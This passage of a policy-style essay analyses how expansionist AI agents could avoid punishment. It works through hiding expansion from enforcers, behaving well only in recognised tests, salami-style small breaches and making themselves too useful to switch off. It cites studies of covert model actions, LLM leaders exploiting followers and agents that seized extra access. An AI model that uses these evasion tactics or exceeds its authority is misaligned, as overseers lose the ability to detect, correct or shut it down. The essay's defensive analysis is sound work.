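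Enforcers couldn't safely let a fast-growing agent keep running until the next Thursday court, but they could suspend it immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. Suspension can still be a mild first step if it is brief and they can fully restore the agent's access. Someone must also be available to hear the appeal, and many agents today have no clear way to reach a person, even to report misconduct.

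### When the enforcer becomes the dominant power

An enforcer strong enough to stop an expansionist may also be strong enough to dominate the members it protects. The pooled funds that help punishment survive in evolutionary models carry the same danger. Suppose that ten agents start with 10 units each, and one grows to 30. If each of the other nine gives 4 units to a guard, the guard has 36 and can defeat the expansionist. The nine keep a total of 54, so seven of them together could still overpower the guard. But if the guard kept the expansionist's 30 units, it would have 66, more than the other nine combined.

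Delay makes this problem worse. If the expansionist reaches 45 units before the others act, a guard needs more than half of their 90 units to defeat it, which leaves them too few to overpower the guard. They could instead give three guards 16 units each. The guards would have 48 units together, and the others would keep 42, enough to defeat any two guards. But they would have to trust the three not to combine against them.

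Competition between guards helps only if each guard cares about losing members. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, model agents that hand control to a leader in return for sharing a fixed cost. The leader can exploit them, and they can leave. If the cost is 1 per round and a group of m agents shares it equally, one departure raises the leader's own share by

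1/(m − 1) − 1/m = 1/[m(m − 1)].

The leader's loss when a member leaves is proportional to 1/6 in a group of three but only 1/182 in a group of 14, so a leader has less reason to treat each member well as the group grows. With Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' values, exploiting one member for five rounds earns the leader 1.96. If the member then leaves for good, the leader loses 2.26 in a group of seven but only 1.70 in a group of eight. Groups of more than seven therefore can't rely on the threat of departure to deter exploitation. Groups of fewer than three save too little to make up for the loss of control. With at most seven members per group, thirty agents would need at least five leaders.

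They then ran ten simulations with 30 agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. At least two groups of three to seven members existed at the same time in 117 of 200 periods, but leaders still exploited the agents in their groups, whether those agents belonged to people or to anyone else. In runs that began with a single leader, leaders took 104.4% of the gains from cooperation, which left their followers worse off than if they had stayed independent. In runs that began with independent agents, leaders took 91.9%.

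The rules forced exploited members to leave, but leaders could recruit replacements, and some expected to. Shown the same situations, the larger GPT-6 Sol chose to begin new exploitation 42% of the time, compared with 32% for Luna, and its explanations mentioned replacing members more often. These leaders shared costs and did not police anyone, but a guard that can easily replace its customers has the same weak incentive not to exploit them. A large cloud company or AI developer would hardly notice losing one customer.

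Concentrating power doesn't necessarily bring better results. When Rehm let one agent pass laws alone in a fishery that couldn't feed everyone, the share of runs in which the group survived without starvation rose from 2.5% to 15%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Keeping the vote but letting agents reason for longer raised that share to 27.5%.

Burgess (2026) warns in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* that a central authority can also capture a peer-reporting system and use it for its own ends, though he offers no data on how often this happens. Valencia's farmers have some protection against this because they elect their officials, who irrigate from the same canals.

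Ruan and Zhang propose a panel of at least five human judges, each of whom posts a deposit that the others can confiscate by a two-thirds vote. They calculate that bribing enough judges would cost 67–80% of the value of the project at stake. They call this economically irrational, but a briber who could take the whole project would still profit. With five judges, the briber would have to compensate four of them for deposits worth a fifth of the project each, and would keep the remaining fifth. Each deposit would have to exceed a quarter of the project's value for the bribes to cost more than the project is worth.

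## How expansion avoids punishment

An AI agent can keep expanding without defeating or bribing those who would punish it if they don't notice the expansion, don't consider it serious enough to act on, or depend on the agent too much to stop it.

### When hiding does better than restraint

Suppose a population contains 10 agents that expand openly, 10 that expand only where nobody is likely to notice, and 80 that hold back. Without enforcement, the open expansionists grow in number by 20% a month, the restrained agents by 5%, and the hidden expansionists by 12% because hiding slows them down. Enforcers remove a fifth of the open expansionists every month, so that group shrinks by 4% (1.20 × 0.80 = 0.96).

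The outcome then depends on d, the share of hidden expansionists that enforcers remove each month. The hidden group grows faster than the restrained one when 1.12 × (1 − d) > 1.05, that is, when d is below 6.25%.

| Hidden expansionists removed each month | Hidden share after five years | Restrained share after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86% | 14% |
| 3% | 49% | 51% |
| 6.25% | 11% | 89% |
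| 10% | 1% | 99% |

Open expansionists make up less than 0.1% of the population in every row. Someone who looked only for open expansion would conclude that the penalties had worked, even where hidden expansionists are 86% of all agents. Removing open expansionists faster would not help the restrained agents against the hidden ones.

Deterrence has the same weakness. Suppose an agent faces a 60% chance of punishment for an open grab worth 10 and a 10% chance for a quiet one worth 6, and would end up 40 worse off if punished. The open grab is worthwhile only if the chance of punishment is below about 20%, and the quiet one only if it is below about 13%, so the agent gives up the open grab and makes the quiet one.

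### States and AI models that lie low

Deng Xiaoping, China's leader in the 1980s, famously advised his country to hide its capabilities and bide its time. Rush Doshi argues in *The Long Game* (2021) that China kept a low profile after the Cold War to avoid alarming the United States, and became more assertive after the 2008 financial crisis, when American power seemed to be declining. Others read Deng's phrase as ordinary advice to be modest and avoid quarrels. A weak country would behave much the same under either reading, so its neighbours can't easily tell which is right until it is strong.

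AI developers have a similar problem when a model behaves well in tests. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, gave models chances to act covertly, such as by withholding or distorting information that people needed. Training OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against such conduct reduced its rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks nobody is testing it.

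Fear of a penalty can even encourage expansion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, gathered more access to avoid disqualification. They were trying to pass a test, which is very different from hiding an ambition for years, but their behaviour is still some evidence against the argument that penalties produce restraint.

### What hiding costs

The hidden agents in the example did well partly because hiding cut their growth only from 20% to 12%. If it cut their growth to 7%, enforcers would need to remove only 1.9% of them a month to hold them level with the restrained agents. If it cut their growth below 5%, they would fall behind even without enforcement. Making hidden agents grow more slowly can therefore help as much as catching more offenders.

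Large-scale expansion is also harder to hide because computers use electricity, which shows up on someone's bill. Suppose an agent's monthly chance of removal rises by one percentage point for every 1,000 processors it holds. Hiding then stops being worthwhile at 6,250 processors. This limits the size of each agent but not the number of agents, and 1,000 agents with 5,000 processors each would together hold 5 million. Enforcers would have to connect the cases to see the scale of the problem.

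Hidden strength also can't deter anyone. The economist Thomas Schelling makes this point about China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, in a footnote to *The Art of Commitment* (1966). If China wanted to stop the United Nations forces before they reached its border, sending its army in early and openly might have persuaded them to halt. China instead sent its army in secretly, which gave it a large advantage from surprise but no chance of deterring anyone. Similarly, an AI agent that conceals its copies can't use them to bargain or to deter rivals. This matters less to an agent that plans to strike first.

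An agent that can't tell whether anyone is watching may hold back even when nobody is. Suppose 30% of its opportunities to take something worth 10 are tests, failing a test would lose it 40, and it would get away with every real grab. If it can't tell tests from real opportunities, it faces a 30% chance of punishment, above the 20% needed to deter it. But if it recognises four-fifths of the tests, only 6 of every 76 opportunities that look real are tests, or about 8%. It will behave well in the tests it recognises and expand almost everywhere else. Developers who keep the models that pass their tests may also be selecting for the ability to recognise tests.

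### Gains too small to fight over

Open expansion can also escape punishment if each step is small. Schelling compares it to the behavior of a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and soon the adults are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Most commitments aren't enforced against violations below some threshold, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is. No government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered over its border. But an unchallenged trespass can become a precedent for a larger one.

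Political scientists call this approach salami tactics. The name goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have cut off his rivals "like slices of salami". *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) defines the approach as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence without provoking major retaliation. A fait accompli is a change made without the other side's consent, which the other side must then either accept or try to reverse.

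In Maass's model, the rival gives way when

r > v × (i + x),

where r is what retaliation would cost it, v is the chance that retaliation would succeed, i is what it has just lost, and x is what it expects to lose later if it gives way.

Suppose an agent plans to take 40 units from a company in ten steps of 4. Responding costs the company 9 units and has a 50% chance of reversing the latest step and preventing the rest. If the company thinks each step is the last, it expects to save only 2 by responding, so it gives way ten times and loses all 40. If it recognised the plan at the first step, it would expect to save 20 and would respond. By the seventh step, it has already lost 24 and can protect only the remaining 16. Responding would then save 8 on average, which is less than it costs, so the company does better to give way even if it now recognises the plan.

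The expansionist therefore benefits if each step looks like the last, or like an accident. Maass gives the example of Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, when Vladimir Putin described the soldiers as local self-defence groups and admitted only later that Russian servicemen had been involved. With AI agents, the innocent explanation will often be true because software makes many errors, so a pattern is harder to see. If the 40 units came from ten companies instead of one, recognising the pattern wouldn't be enough to prompt a response, because each company would have only 4 units at stake and none would gain by responding alone.

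Small concessions can also weaken the victim's position in the next dispute. Suppose a state holds 50 of 100 units, its percentage chance of winning a war equals its holdings, and fighting would reduce its expected winnings by 5 units. It expects 45 from war, so it accepts a demand that leaves it with 45. Next time it expects 40, and after five demands it has 25. This state looks only one step ahead, but the political scientist James Fearon found a similar gradual decline in a model whose states foresee how the game will unfold. The state that shrinks isn't always the one receiving the demands.

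### How often states take land this way

Altman (2017), in *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, counted 112 times between 1918 and 2016 when one state seized territory from another by fait accompli, and only 13 when a publicly declared threat persuaded a state to hand over land. According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), 28 of the 112 were immediate attempts by victims to retake what they had just lost, which leaves 84 distinct cases. From 1945 onward, there were 82 seizures by fait accompli and two successful threats. The figures exclude conquests by brute force, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

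These numbers show that states usually gain land through small seizures when they don't simply conquer it, but not that small seizures are safe. If each of the 28 attempts to retake land followed a different seizure, a third of the victims fought back at once. In 1982, Argentina wrongly expected Britain to accept the loss of the Falkland Islands. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman's book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024 and shows that miscalculated faits accomplis have started many wars since 1945.

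An AI agent may be able to judge the threshold better than Argentina did, because a developer's agents may test the same boundary thousands of times, while a government can seize a given island only rarely. Each unanswered attempt reveals a little more about what enforcers will tolerate, though every attempt also gives them a chance to notice.

### Making small breaches risky

Schelling suggests that defenders who can't respond to every minor violation should acquire a reputation for sometimes responding when they don't have to. He compares this to placing an occasional booby trap at random. In the ten-step example, an agent gains 4 from each step. If it would lose 40 when punished, responding to one breach in ten is enough to deter it, because it breaks even when the chance of punishment is about 9%. The defender's average loss from responding falls from 9 per breach to 0.9.

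But each response would still cost the company 9 and, counting only that breach, save it 2. The company would be tempted to make an exception every time, so the threat needs a rule or an automatic system that removes the choice. Stigler's warning against punishing small offences severely also applies.

A mild response can work if it takes away the gain. In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman recommends concentrating on deterrence and reversal rather than defence. He thinks the best tool is often a tripwire, such as the small Western garrison in Berlin during the Cold War, because attacking even a small force risks a wider war. He also warns that placing a tripwire can provoke the other side. Maass puts more weight on preventing the seizure, because a threat to retaliate afterwards leaves the victim with the painful decision of whether to escalate.

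Prevention looks more practical for AI agents than for disputed islands. A permission system can refuse a request in milliseconds, and refusing it a thousand times takes little more effort than refusing it once. A tripwire could suspend an agent whenever it uses a credential outside an approved list, however little the agent took. This would replace a gradual scale with a clear line, and salami tactics work when there is no clear line.

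Prevention matters more when a step is hard to reverse. An owner can usually take back a server, but nobody can undo an intruder's copying of data. Russia's prime minister estimated that sanctions over Ukraine had cost the country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, and Russia kept Crimea. Maass thinks Putin expected a milder penalty, but also valued the territory highly and thought anyone was unlikely to take it back. Enforcers therefore need much larger penalties when they cannot reverse an expansionist's gains than when they can.

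### Too useful to switch off

People may also see an agent's expansion and object to it, but do nothing because they depend on the agent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI tries to seize power. Economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less leverage over institutions.

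Competition makes it hard to stop handing decisions to AI. A company that insists on close human supervision may lose to one that lets AI decide faster, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Individuals will find it increasingly hard to opt out, much as most people can't easily deal with the courts without a lawyer. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with human influence in general, but their argument implies that punishing an agent by switching it off harms people more the more they rely on it.

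Suppose an agent's overreach costs the company using it 2 a month, or 24 over the coming year. The agent's proper work is worth 10 a month, which the company would lose until it found a replacement. If finding one takes a month, switching the agent off costs 10 and is worthwhile. If it takes three months, switching the agent off costs 30, and the company does better to tolerate the overreach. A very useful agent that is easy to replace therefore has less protection than a moderately useful one that nobody knows how to replace.

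Customers' dependence may be one reason OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol after the attack on Hugging Face but withdrew the research model, which had no customers.

Governments could also come to depend on AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can be less responsive to its citizens. If taxes on AI companies' profits supplied 60% of a government's revenue, a shutdown that halved those profits would cut revenue by about 30%. The companies could also spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco firms did for decades. Asking the state to control these companies might therefore strengthen a state that no longer needs its citizens' support.

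Much of this growth would break no rules, so there would be nothing to punish. An agent that receives more access because its principals find it useful isn't expansionist. But if it later exceeds its authority, removing it will be much harder than it would have been at the start.

Even defences against expansionist agents could make people dependent on powerful AIs. Carlsmith thinks that people may well be able to prevent a single superintelligent AI from becoming powerful enough to take over, but his optimism relies on help from other powerful AIs. If one of those began to overreach, switching it off might leave people exposed to the agent it was guarding against.

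*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Backlash could interrupt that progress and give people time to preserve alternatives. OpenAI kept its products on sale during its two pauses, so the pauses did little to reduce anyone's dependence.

The more direct remedy is to keep a replacement ready. In the example above, a spare system that cut the replacement time from three months to one would let the company switch the agent off at a cost of 10 instead of tolerating overreach that costs 24. With a 50% chance of overreach each year, the spare would be worth up to 7 a year. But a competitor without a spare would save the expense every year until its own agent overreached, and in a close market it might win customers before then. Companies may therefore keep spares only if a regulator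 or an insurer requires them.
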